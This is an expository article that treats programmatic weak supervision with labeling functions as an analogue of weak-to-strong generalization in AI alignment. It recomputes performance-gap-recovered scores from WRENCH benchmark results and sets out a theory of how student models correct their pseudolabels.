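# Programmatic weak supervision as an experimental analogue of weak-to-strong generalization

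## The two settings and how their parts correspond

Programmatic weak supervision is a way to build training data for machine learning without labeling every example by hand. People write short programs that each label some of the examples, a statistical procedure combines the programs' outputs, and a model trains on the result. Weak-to-strong generalization is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers train a large model on the predictions of a smaller, less accurate one and measure how much the large model outperforms the smaller one. The small model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

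In both settings, a model trained on faulty labels often ends up more accurate than the labels, even though training penalizes it for every departure from them. The labels in programmatic weak supervision come from rules that are easy to write, and anyone can look up exactly where the rules fail. If the two settings are alike, experiments with rules could therefore teach us something about supervising superhuman models, meaning systems that outperform people at the task. Judging how alike they are starts with what each setting consists of.

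### From a rule to a trained model

The basic unit of programmatic weak supervision is the labeling function, a short program or rule that either labels an example or abstains. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) first set out the method in this form in *Data Programming*. The method allows labeling functions to be wrong, to contradict one another, and to abstain on much of the data.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a deliberately crude labeling function to sort movie reviews. It votes positive if the review contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. If both words occur, the version they ran on real reviews votes according to the more frequent word and abstains on a tie. Labeling functions in working projects can look much the same. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel*,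 give a biomedical example from their open-source system of the same name. The function checks whether "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease in a sentence. It votes true if the chemical comes first and false if the disease does, and it abstains if the word is missing.

With only one labeling function there are no votes to combine, so suppose a second one votes positive on "masterpiece" and negative on "refund". Here are five invented reviews and what happens to each.

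| Review | True sentiment | "Incredible"/"horrible" rule | "Masterpiece"/"refund" rule | Combined probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "An incredible cast, and a script to match." | Positive | Positive | Abstains | 0.80 |
| 2. "Horrible pacing. I left early." | Negative | Negative | Abstains | 0.20 |
| 3. "Incredible that anyone paid to make this. I want a refund." | Negative | Positive | Negative | 0.31 |
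| 4. "The horrible aunt steals every scene of this lovely comedy." | Positive | Negative | Abstains | 0.20 |
| 5. "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." | Positive | Abstains | Abstains | No label |

The label model produces the last column by combining the votes into one label or label probability per example. Majority vote is the most straightforward choice (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*), but it would leave review 3 tied. Many label models instead weight each function by its accuracy, which they can infer from the pattern of agreement among the functions, without any true labels. Suppose the first rule is right 80% of the time when it votes and the second 90%. Suppose also that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that the two rules err independently among reviews of the same true sentiment. If review 3 is really positive,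 the first rule is right and the second is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If it is really negative, the first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the review is positive is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

These outputs are pseudolabels: training labels that come from a rule or a model and may be wrong. The one for review 4 is wrong, because "horrible" there describes a character and not the film. Review 5 has no pseudolabel, so coverage, the share of examples that receive one, is four in five. (Real reviews would be less obliging.)

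Finally, the end model trains on the combined labels, and people use this model on new reviews. Its training set includes reviews 1 to 4 and thousands of others, but not review 5. In their 2016 paper, Ratner and colleagues weight the training loss by the label model's probabilities. On review 3, the end model's loss is 0.69 times the penalty for failing to predict negative plus 0.31 times the penalty for failing to predict positive.

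The two rules depend on only four words, whereas the end model takes the whole review as input, usually through a network pretrained on a large amount of text. Phrases like "lovely comedy" will appear in many other reviews with positive pseudolabels. If the end model learns that association, it may classify review 4 as positive, contrary to the label it trained on. This is an example of pseudolabel correction, in which the student is more accurate than its pseudolabels on the examples that have them. The end model may also classify review 5 correctly, even though neither rule labeled it. This is an example of coverage expansion, which is good performance on examples that received no pseudolabel.

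Neither correction nor coverage expansion has to happen. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words can put a large weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and none on anything else. It then fits the rule perfectly, repeats all its mistakes, and has no basis for a guess about review 5. They also trained a better-equipped student, a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT (a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers), on the IMDb collection of movie reviews. Where the rule voted on truly negative reviews, it was wrong 11% of the time, and the student was wrong only 4% of the time in the worst of five training runs. On truly positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the student corrected the rule only on negative reviews. Where the rule abstained, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29%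 for positive ones, against 50% for coin-flipping, so there was coverage expansion on both classes.

Projects with more and better rules do well. Ratner and colleagues report that Snorkel came within 3.60% on average of the performance achieved with large hand-labeled training sets, across two deployments and four public datasets.

### A small model in a person's place

Developers steer chat models largely by having people compare outputs and training the models to produce the kind people prefer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, addresses the worry that this will stop working once models produce things people cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. That situation was hard to study directly, so the team studied a smaller version of the problem, with a small model in place of the person.

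The experiment needs three trained models. On the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half. They finetuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of the first half and used it to predict pseudolabels for the second half. They then finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those pseudolabels. For comparison, they finetuned the same large pretrained model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which is how well the student can do with correct labels.

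Under this procedure, the small model would assign a probability to each of the five reviews above, including review 5. It needs no trigger word to produce one, and the setup has no option to abstain.

The team's measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

If the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, a PGR of 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

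The PGR formula takes the supervisor's score as its zero point, and a large pretrained model may beat that score before it trains on any weak labels. A high PGR therefore does not by itself show that the weak labels contributed much. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the small supervisor averaged 52.6% across five question-answering benchmarks. The largest student scored 79.4% without finetuning, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 87.0% after training on true ones. The weakly trained student has a PGR of 0.97, but the student without finetuning would already have 0.78. *Trust Functions* instead reports a quantity called recovery, which takes the score without finetuning as its zero point and is 87% for the same weakly trained student.

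Burns and colleagues ran their experiments on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, all converted to two-way classification, plain finetuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when they added a confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where these differ from the weak labels. The confidence loss helped most when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, where median recovery had been only about 25% without it.

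Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model must predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, plain finetuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to how human judgment is used in training chat models, so its low figure deserves more weight than the better results on the language datasets.

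Work at Anthropic has since surpassed these numbers on a similar task, predicting preferences between chat responses. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported it in April 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the supervisor and 4 billion for the student, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the true labels.

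### Matching the parts

When Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization, they called the problem "a special type of weakly supervised learning" and cited earlier work on Snorkel. In May 2024, Lang and colleagues, who came to the problem from weak supervision, published a theory that treats a set of rules and a weaker language model as the same kind of object, a function that gives each example a label or abstains. An OpenAI grant program for superalignment (the alignment of superhuman systems) partly funded their work.

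In July, Changho Shin, who worked on weak supervision at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described his group's work in Snorkel AI's blog post *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024). OpenAI's experiments had inspired the work, and Shin compared the idea to a child teaching an adult to recognize cars. The child recognizes a car by its wheels. The adult learns from the child's labels but can also use the body shape and headlights, and can then recognize a car that has lost its wheels. By December, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had run both settings in one study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. A small language model supervised a larger one on 19 datasets, and a Snorkel label model supervised a small neural network on 9 others.

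The survey by Zhang and colleagues counts pretrained models and individual crowd workers among the usual kinds of labeling function. By that definition, the OpenAI experiment is formally a programmatic weak supervision pipeline, not just analogous to one. It has one labeling function that never abstains and a trivial label model. A person who rates a superhuman model's answers would also count as a labeling function. But the definition leaves open nearly everything that could make the student's task easy or hard. The table compares the two settings on those properties.

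| | Rules and end model | Small model and large model | People and superhuman model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label source | Labeling functions that people write, plus a label model | A small pretrained model after finetuning on true labels | People who judge the model's outputs |
| Errors | Systematic, and traceable to a word or pattern in the rule | Systematic, with no short description | No clear entry: the errors people will make on work beyond them are largely unknown |
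| Abstention | Built in; often most of the data gets no label from a given rule | None in the original setup; later work filters out doubtful labels | No clear entry: people can decline to judge, but may not know when they should |
| Number of sources | Usually several, often dependent on one another | Usually one | Several people, possibly with help from other models |
| Student's advantage | Uses the whole input and a pretrained representation; a rule uses a few features | More parameters and more pretraining | Better at the task than its supervisors, for reasons that depend on how developers train it |
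| Access to truth | A small labeled development set and a labeled test set | True labels for supervisor, ceiling and evaluation | No clear entry: where people cannot judge an output, nobody has a true label for it |

Rules and small models make errors that are alike in one respect. Lang and colleagues stress that in neither case does a random process corrupt the labels, since the same input always gets the same label, right or wrong. Much of the older theory of learning from noisy labels assumes random corruption, so it fits neither setting well. The errors differ in how easily they can be found. Anyone can find where the movie rule goes wrong by searching the reviews for "horrible" and "incredible" and reading the results, but nobody can compile a small language model's mistakes that way. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors may be of a different type altogether.

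Researchers have since partly filled the gap in the middle column of the abstention row. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its labels is correct. They keep only the labels with the highest estimates, so in effect the supervisor abstains on the rest. Training the network requires true labels from a related dataset, whereas a rule needs none to abstain because it does so whenever its trigger word is missing.

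The distinction between single and multiple supervisors, by contrast, has begun to fade. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) ask which weak supervisors a given student should learn from when several may label the same data. They list language models of different sizes, heuristic rules and labeling functions, language models acting as judges, and human experts. The kind of supervisor matters less here than which of its errors the student learns.

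The availability of true labels, in the last row, limits what anyone can measure. Ratner and colleagues assume a small labeled set for developing the rules and a separate one for the final test, both far smaller than a training set. Burns and colleagues use true labels much more heavily, which they acknowledge is a convenience of the experiment. Tasks that people cannot evaluate would have no true labels and therefore no ceiling, so PGR could not be computed.

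### Two steps that can fail separately

Applying findings about labeling rules to human supervisors requires two inferences, first from rules to small models and then from small models to people, and either can fail even if the other holds.

Suppose a training method stops end models from copying the movie rule's mistakes by discouraging heavy reliance on any single word. It would do well against the error on "horrible", which depends entirely on that word. But it might do nothing against the mistakes of a small language model, which don't depend on a single word in this way. The experiment on rules would still be sound, but its result would apply only to rules.

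A method could also pass that test, working with both rules and small models as supervisors, and still fail with human supervisors. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes far more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the limitations of their work.

Rules resemble people more than the small model in the OpenAI experiment does in two respects. Like rules, people can abstain on hard cases and disagree with one another. Rule-based experiments may therefore bear directly on questions about abstention and the number of sources, without a small model as an intermediate step. The small-to-large pairing looks like the better guide to the student's advantage, because the capability gap between student and supervisor is wider.

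Results can fail to transfer even between two setups in the middle column. One of the best methods that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found estimates how reliable each weak label is and recomputes the label probabilities from those estimates, much as a label model does. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score on the held-out evaluation rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects that its way of eliciting the larger model's own preferences was too crude, and that a better one might have made the method work.

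## Measuring a rule-trained model as a weak-to-strong experiment

Papers on programmatic weak supervision seldom report PGR, but many publish the three scores needed to calculate it. The combined rules are the weak supervisor, the end model trained on their labels is the strong student, and the same end model trained on true labels gives the strong ceiling. An old benchmark of labeling functions can therefore be reused as a set of weak-to-strong experiments. Calculating PGR from these scores is easy, but it is harder to decide how to score a supervisor that leaves many examples unlabeled.

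### Four results from published scores

For *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) gathered 22 datasets and existing rules for labeling them. They scored each label model directly on the test set, then trained end models on its labels and, for comparison, on the true ones. The table uses majority vote as the label model and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, as the student. The student and ceiling scores are averages over five training runs. *WRENCH* predates PGR, so this report calculates PGR from the published scores, as it does throughout this section.

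| Dataset | Rules | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (accuracy) | 63.84 | 86.88 | 91.39 | (86.88 − 63.84) / (91.39 − 63.84) = 23.04 / 27.55 = 0.84 |
| IMDb (accuracy) | 71.04 | 85.76 | 93.25 | (85.76 − 71.04) / (93.25 − 71.04) = 14.72 / 22.21 = 0.66 |
| ChemProt (accuracy) | 49.04 | 56.85 | 86.98 | (56.85 − 49.04) / (86.98 − 49.04) = 7.81 / 37.94 = 0.21 |
| CDR (F1) | 60.31 | 55.07 | 65.86 | (55.07 − 60.31) / (65.86 − 60.31) = −5.24 / 5.55 = −0.94 |

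In AG News, the model sorts news articles into four topics, and the nine rules match keywords. IMDb is the movie-review task from the previous section, here with five rules. In ChemProt, the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein as one of ten types. In CDR, it identifies statements that a chemical causes a disease. The CDR scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

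On AG News, RoBERTa recovers most of the gap. On ChemProt, it recovers a fifth of the gap and stays 30 points below its score with true labels. The average ChemProt rule is right on only 47% of the training examples where it votes. On CDR, the student performs worse than the rules used to train it.

Newer scores give much the same picture. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, trained RoBERTa on majority-vote labels from the same rules and got 85.9% on AG News, 84.6% on IMDb and 58.3% on ChemProt. Their paper has no strong ceiling in the sense used here, because its fully supervised models train only on the much smaller validation sets. With WRENCH's supervisor and ceiling scores, the 2025 students have these PGRs:

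- AG News: (85.9 − 63.84) / (91.39 − 63.84) = 22.06 / 27.55 = 0.80
- IMDb: (84.6 − 71.04) / (93.25 − 71.04) = 13.56 / 22.21 = 0.61
- ChemProt: (58.3 − 49.04) / (86.98 − 49.04) = 9.26 / 37.94 = 0.24

All three are within 0.05 of the 2021 values.

### What rules score when they abstain

Suppose a set of rules covers 40% of the examples in a two-class task and is right on 85% of those. The student is right on 80% of all examples, and the ceiling is 90%. What is the PGR?

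If the supervisor's score is 85%, PGR is (80 − 85) / (90 − 85) = −1, and the student appears to do worse than its supervisor. But the 85% covers only the 40% of examples where at least one rule applied, while the student had to label every example. The rules can be scored on the same examples as the student by guessing at random between the two classes wherever they abstain. Their accuracy is then 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 50 = 64%, and PGR is (80 − 64) / (90 − 64) = 16 / 26, or about 0.62. Counting every abstention as an error instead gives the rules 34% and the same student a PGR of 46 / 56, or about 0.82.

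When the rules abstain, replacing each abstention with a random guess seems the best default. PGR compares systems on the same examples, so the supervisor needs an answer for each one, and a random guess adds no information that the rules don't contain. If one class is much more common, always guessing that class is a stronger baseline. Counting abstentions as errors scores the rules below chance on those examples, which makes any student look better by comparison. The rules' score on only the examples they cover is also a sensible baseline, provided that the student and the ceiling are scored on the same examples.

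The same problem arises with a real dataset, ChemProt. *Stronger Than You Think* reports that the original rules cover 86.4% of the test set and label 55.1% of the covered examples correctly. WRENCH's 49.04% is the accuracy on the whole test set, with ties broken at random. An example without votes is in effect a ten-way tie, so a random guess is right one time in ten. This accounts for the difference between the two figures, as 0.864 × 55.1 + 0.136 × 10 = 49.0. Using 55.1% in the formula by mistake would give a PGR of (56.85 − 55.1) / (86.98 − 55.1) = 0.05 instead of 0.21.

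The choice of measure also affects how much the supervisor appears to improve when the rules do. The 2025 team tightened the ChemProt rules, one of which had searched for "not" and could match "notable". Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, while accuracy on covered examples rose eight points, from 55% to 63%. With random guesses on uncovered examples, the supervisor's overall accuracy rose by only about four points, because the new rules cover fewer examples.

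### Correction and coverage need separate scores

Even with a sensible baseline, a single PGR mixes two abilities. Suppose the 90% ceiling in the invented case comes from scores of 93% on covered examples and 88% on uncovered ones. Here are two students that both score 80% overall.

| | Rules with coin flips | Student A | Student B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered examples (40%) | 85% | 89% | 74% | 93% |
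| Uncovered examples (60%) | 50% | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| All examples | 64% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| PGR on covered examples | 0 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 | −11 / 8 = −1.38 | 1 |
| PGR on uncovered examples | 0 | 24 / 38 = 0.63 | 34 / 38 = 0.89 | 1 |
| PGR on all examples | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |

The two students have the same overall PGR, but Student A corrects its supervisor, while Student B makes more mistakes than the rules on the examples where they vote and makes up for this on the examples they do not cover. This difference is important for weak-to-strong generalization because the OpenAI setup has no uncovered examples, so its PGR measures only correction. Overall PGR here mostly reflects coverage expansion, because 0.6 × 38 = 22.8 of the 26 points between the rules and the ceiling lie on uncovered examples.

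The same estimate works roughly for the real datasets. AG News rules cover 69% of the training articles. If coverage is the same on the test set, a random guess among four topics fills in the rest, and the ceiling model is equally accurate on both parts, then 0.31 × (91.39 − 25) = 20.5 of the 27.55 points, or about three quarters of the gap, come from articles that no rule covers. On IMDb, where the rules cover 88%, the share is about one quarter. The best PGR in the first table may therefore owe more to coverage expansion than to correction. WRENCH publishes one score per model for the whole test set, so its tables don't separate the two effects. Reporting covered and uncovered examples separately takes little work, and Lang and colleagues did so for their movie rule.

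### What else moves the number

PGR becomes erratic when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling, because it divides by the gap between them. On CDR the gap is 5.55 points, and the student's score had a standard deviation of 3.47 points across five training runs, so one standard deviation changes PGR by 0.63. On AG News, a standard deviation of 0.98 points changes it by less than 0.04. The ceiling is also an estimate. On WRENCH's YouTube spam comments, the student scored 96.56% and the ceiling 95.68%, for a PGR of 12.56 / 11.68 = 1.08. That difference in scores is about two comments in a test set of 250.

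The label model matters because it sets the supervisor's score as well as the student's training labels. WRENCH includes two alternatives to majority vote that estimate how accurate each rule is. One is Dawid–Skene, which dates from 1979, and the other is MeTaL, from 2019. On CDR they produce this:

| Label model | Rules (F1) | RoBERTa student (F1) | Ceiling (F1) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 50.43 | 50.77 | 65.86 | 0.34 / 15.43 = 0.02 |
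| Majority vote | 60.31 | 55.07 | 65.86 | −5.24 / 5.55 = −0.94 |
| MeTaL, with label probabilities | 69.61 | 59.19 | 65.86 | −10.42 / −3.75 = 2.78 |

The Dawid–Skene student has the lowest F1 of the three but a better PGR than the majority-vote student, because its supervisor is so weak. MeTaL's PGR of 2.78 is meaningless, because the student scores ten points below the rules and the ceiling is also below them, so the two minus signs cancel. With MeTaL combining their votes, the rules beat RoBERTa on CDR even when RoBERTa trains on true labels, so the supposed weak supervisor is the stronger of the two on this task. A PGR calculation should start by checking that the ceiling is well above the supervisor, which is not the case on CDR.

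A more accurate student can have a lower PGR. On IMDb, WRENCH's simplest student is logistic regression on features from BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. It scores 76.93% against a ceiling of 81.56%, so its PGR is 5.89 / 10.52 = 0.56. Finetuning the whole of BERT raises the student's accuracy to 79.73% and the ceiling to 91.58%, so PGR falls to 8.69 / 20.54 = 0.42. The finetuned student leaves more of its ability unused. Accuracy matters more if one wants a good classifier, and PGR matters more if one wants to know how much of a model's ability weak labels can bring out.

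All of those students use pretraining, but WRENCH's sequence-tagging tasks also include students without it. On one of these tasks, finding disease names in biomedical abstracts (the NCBI-Disease dataset), majority vote reaches an F1 of 78.44. A network trained from scratch on the rules' labels reaches 72.44, with a ceiling of 79.39, so its PGR is −6.00 / 0.95 = −6.3. BERT reaches 77.93, with a ceiling of 84.05, so its PGR is −0.51 / 5.61 = −0.09. Both students do worse than the rules. Pretraining raises F1 by 5.5 points, a useful but ordinary improvement, yet the two PGRs differ by about six because the denominator for the network trained from scratch is so small.

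Finally, the same models can look very different under F1 and accuracy. WRENCH's text-message dataset has 73 rules for telling spam from ordinary messages. The rules average 97% accuracy when they vote, but together they cover only 41% of the training messages, and majority vote gets an F1 of 23.97 on the test set. This is probably because spam is rare, so guessing on the uncovered messages produces many false alarms. RoBERTa reaches 94.17 against a ceiling of 96.31, so PGR is 70.20 / 72.34 = 0.97.

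Conversely, accuracy can hide an improvement. *Stronger Than You Think* includes Claude9 (unrelated to Anthropic's model), a dataset of sentences from terms of service, over 90% of which belong to one class. A model finetuned on 200 true labels scores 91.3% accuracy, and one trained on the rules' labels before that finetuning scores 91.4%. Their macro F1 scores, which average F1 over the nine classes and so weight rare classes equally, are 34.9 and 55.8. The choice of measure would distort a PGR in the same way, although this experiment doesn't measure one because both models use true labels.

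### Fair comparisons with language-model results

Within one dataset, with the supervisor, student architecture and ceiling fixed, PGR is safe to use but adds little, because it is only the student's score on a different scale and ranks training methods in the same order as accuracy. Its appeal is that it seems to allow comparisons across experiments, but most of the problems described above arise in those comparisons.

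Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on two-way tasks with roughly balanced classes, and their supervisors labeled every example. The closest matches in WRENCH are the two sentiment datasets, IMDb and Yelp, which have two classes, are scored by accuracy, and have rules that cover 88% and 83% of the training reviews, respectively. Yelp's PGR is (89.91 − 70.21) / (97.13 − 70.21) = 19.70 / 26.92 = 0.73, and IMDb's is 0.66. The comparable figure from Burns and colleagues, for plain finetuning, is about one half.

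The evidence supports the conclusion that students recover a substantial part of the gap in both settings, but not that rules are better supervisors than small models. OpenAI's 22 datasets cover subjects beyond sentiment, including ethics and commonsense reasoning, and some of the recovery on IMDb and Yelp is coverage expansion. RoBERTa is also far smaller than GPT-4, and no common scale measures how much stronger each student is than its supervisor.

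Training methods need to match too. OpenAI's figure of nearly 80% comes from adding the confidence loss, so the plain RoBERTa results are the wrong comparison for it. WRENCH includes a rough counterpart, COSINE, in which the student also learns from its own confident predictions, including on examples that no rule covered. With majority-vote labels, COSINE raises RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb to 88.22%, for a PGR of 17.18 / 22.21 = 0.77. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types, it raises PGR from 5.48 / 35.88 = 0.15 to 17.16 / 35.88 = 0.48. Comparing OpenAI's best method with WRENCH's plainest one could therefore suggest that rules and small models behave quite differently, when much of the difference comes from the training.

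The other results make poor comparisons. ChemProt's 0.21 is a poor match for OpenAI's low figure on reward modeling because ChemProt has ten classes and rules that abstain, and reward modeling has neither. CDR and the text-message dataset use F1, and on CDR the supervisor may not be weaker than the model trained on its labels.

A direct test would hold everything fixed except the source of the labels. One could take the IMDb reviews that the rules cover, finetune a small language model until it matches the rules' accuracy on them, and then train one copy of RoBERTa on the rules' labels and another on the model's. The supervisor's score and the ceiling would then be the same in both runs. If the two copies differed by more than the noise between training runs, the cause would be the kind of mistakes in the labels, since the number of mistakes would be equal.

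## A theory that covers both settings

Two supervisors can make the same number of mistakes and still give their students very different chances of correcting them. Lang and colleagues explained why in a theory they presented at NeurIPS 2024. In their account, a student corrects a mistake when examples similar to the mislabeled one have correct labels and the student treats similar examples alike. The theorems apply whether the labels come from keyword rules or small language models.

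The theory first sorts the examples. Those with a pseudolabel form the covered set and the rest form the uncovered set. The covered set then splits into examples with a correct pseudolabel and examples with a wrong one. Lang and colleagues do this separately for each true class, because a supervisor can be much better on one class than on another. The "incredible"/"horrible" rule, used alone, sorts the five invented reviews like this:

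| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, correct pseudolabel | 1. "An incredible cast, and a script to match." | 2. "Horrible pacing. I left early." |
| Covered, wrong pseudolabel | 4. "The horrible aunt steals every scene of this lovely comedy." | 3. "Incredible that anyone paid to make this. I want a refund." |
| Uncovered | 5. "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." | None of the five |

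Let *a* be the rule's error rate on the covered examples of one class. The theory assumes that *a* is strictly between zero and one half in every class. It aims to put an upper bound on the student's error rate on the true labels, given how closely the student fits the pseudolabels.

### Why earlier theories miss the effect

In a typical theory of noisy labels, a random process flips each label with a probability that depends only on the true class. If that probability is 20%, about 800 of 1,000 reviews resembling review 4 keep their correct label, and a student that follows the majority gets them right. The rule, however, mislabels all 1,000 because they all contain "horrible", so collecting more of them doesn't correct the error. Some noise models let the flip probability vary with the input, but Lang and colleagues consider these a poor fit too, because a rule's flip probability is always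 0 or 1.

Theories written for labeling functions have a different gap. In their 2016 paper on data programming, Ratner and colleagues proved that the end model's loss approaches the best achievable loss as unlabeled data accumulate, at the same rate as with hand-labeled data. Their proof assumes that once the rules' votes are known, the end model's features carry no further information about the true label. Reviews 2 and 4 have identical votes, so under this assumption they are equally likely to be positive, and the words "lovely comedy" add no evidence. Wording could not help with reviews that no rule votes on either. Lang and colleagues point out that training an end model would then have no benefit.

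*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that holds even when the label model describes the data badly. The bound is the sum of the error from having a limited number of examples, the error in estimating the label model, and a term for the distance between the label model's probabilities and the true ones. Unlimited data would remove the first two terms but not the third.

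Lang and colleagues worked out a slightly tighter form of the third term for the two-word rule. They assumed that the two classes are equally common and that the rule covers them equally often and errs on them equally often. A label model that knows the rule's accuracy gives probability 1 − *a* to the label the rule chose. The true sentiment of a review is certain, so where the rule is right, the label model's probability is off by *a* for each of the two classes, or 2*a* in total. Where the rule is wrong, the total is 2(1 − *a*). The average over covered reviews is therefore

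(1 − *a*) × 2*a* + *a* × 2(1 − *a*) = 4*a*(1 − *a*).

This exceeds *a* whenever *a* is below 3/4, so the bound can never show that a student improves on a rule of any practical use. If the rule is wrong 20% of the time, the bound only guarantees that the student is wrong at most 64% of the time. On an uncovered review, the label model gives each class a probability of one half, and the distance is 1. The bound therefore counts every uncovered review as an error, although a coin flip would get half of them right. The two-word rule covers only 6% of the IMDb movie reviews. With *a* = 0.2, the bound on the overall error would be 0.06 × 0.64 + 0.94 = 0.98, whereas the student that Lang and colleagues trained on this dataset was wrong about 18% of the time.

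Fu and colleagues report that the end model outperformed the label model in four of their seven tasks. One of these was finding commercials in television news, where the rules relied on simple visual cues, such as the black frames that often come before and after commercials. The label model reached an F1 of 88.4, and the end model, a deep network that could pick up subtler features of the image, reached 92.3. Their bound describes how fast errors in the label model shrink with more data, so it does not explain this improvement.

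The closest forerunner of the 2024 theory comes from self-training, in which a model learns from an earlier model's predictions on unlabeled data. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), by Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma, proved that a student can correct its pseudolabels if the data have a property called expansion. The theorem does not allow for abstention, so applying it to rules means counting each abstention as an error. It also requires an error rate below one third in every class. Coverage would therefore have to exceed two thirds, which is more than ten times the two-word rule's coverage.

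### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

The neighborhood of an example is the set of inputs that count as close to it. For a text, this could be all its fluent paraphrases, or all texts within a certain distance of it in a pretrained model's representation. The theorems hold for any choice, as long as the relation is mutual. One neighbor of review 4 is "The wicked aunt steals every scene of this incredible comedy", which has the same sentiment and which the rule labels correctly. Another is "The wicked aunt steals every scene of this lovely comedy", on which the rule abstains. So a review that the rule mislabels can have some neighbors that the rule labels correctly and others that it leaves unlabeled.

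A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbors the same label. A student that labels reviews by their overall tone may well be robust at review 4, but one that has copied the rule is not, because its label changes when "horrible" becomes "wicked" and "lovely" becomes "incredible".

Expansion is a property of the data, and it concerns whole groups of examples. Take two groups, A and B. They satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share *q* of B has enough neighbors in A:

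(share of A that neighbors U) > *c* × (share of B that lies in U)

Suppose B contains the positive reviews that the rule labels correctly and A contains the positive reviews that it mislabels, with *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5. Any subset that makes up 90% of B must then have neighbors in A that make up more than 72% of A. The threshold *q* exempts small subsets, which might consist of unusual reviews that resemble no others.

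Expansion can also be absent. If the rule mislabeled exactly the positive reviews in French, and a paraphrase had to stay in the same language, then no mislabeled positive review would have a correctly labeled neighbor. The value of *c* would be zero, however accurate the rule was on the rest.

Lang and colleagues require expansion only of subsets that a student of the chosen type could produce, such as the set of reviews on which some linear classifier is both correct and robust, because requiring it of every conceivable subset would be a strong assumption. Shin and colleagues later built on these definitions with a theorem in which the expansion comes from examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern.

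### How a student corrects its labels

Suppose a robust student repeats the rule's mistake and calls review 4 negative. It must then also call the version with the "incredible comedy" negative. The pseudolabel there is positive, and correct, so the student's training loss goes up. If most mislabeled reviews have neighbors like this, a robust student cannot copy the rule's errors without also getting many correctly labeled reviews wrong. It can reach a lower training loss by disagreeing with the pseudolabels where they are wrong.

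The proof uses the same link in the opposite direction, starting from correct answers. Suppose the rule labels 800 of 1,000 covered positive reviews correctly and 200 wrongly, so *a* = 0.2. Suppose also that *c* = 0.8 and that the student is perfectly robust and right on 760 of the 800, or 95%. By expansion, at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabeled reviews, or 152, have neighbors among those 760. The student gives these 152 the same label as their neighbors, so it is right on them too. That leaves at most 88 errors, 48 among the mislabeled reviews and 40 among the correctly labeled ones, for an error rate of at most 8.8%, compared with the rule's 20%.

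In that worst case, the student disagrees with its pseudolabels on 40 + 152 = 192 reviews, and 152 of those disagreements are corrections. On another 48 reviews, the student agrees with the rule and both are wrong. The student therefore makes 192 − 152 + 48 = 88 errors, but someone who had only the pseudolabels would count 192.

The correction theorem turns this bookkeeping into a general bound. For the covered examples of one class, let

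- *e* be the student's error rate on the true labels,
- *d* be the share on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel, and
- *r* be the share on which the student is not robust.

The theorem states that

*e* ≤ *d* + *a*(1 − 3*c*/2) + *r* × 2*a*/(1 − 2*a*).

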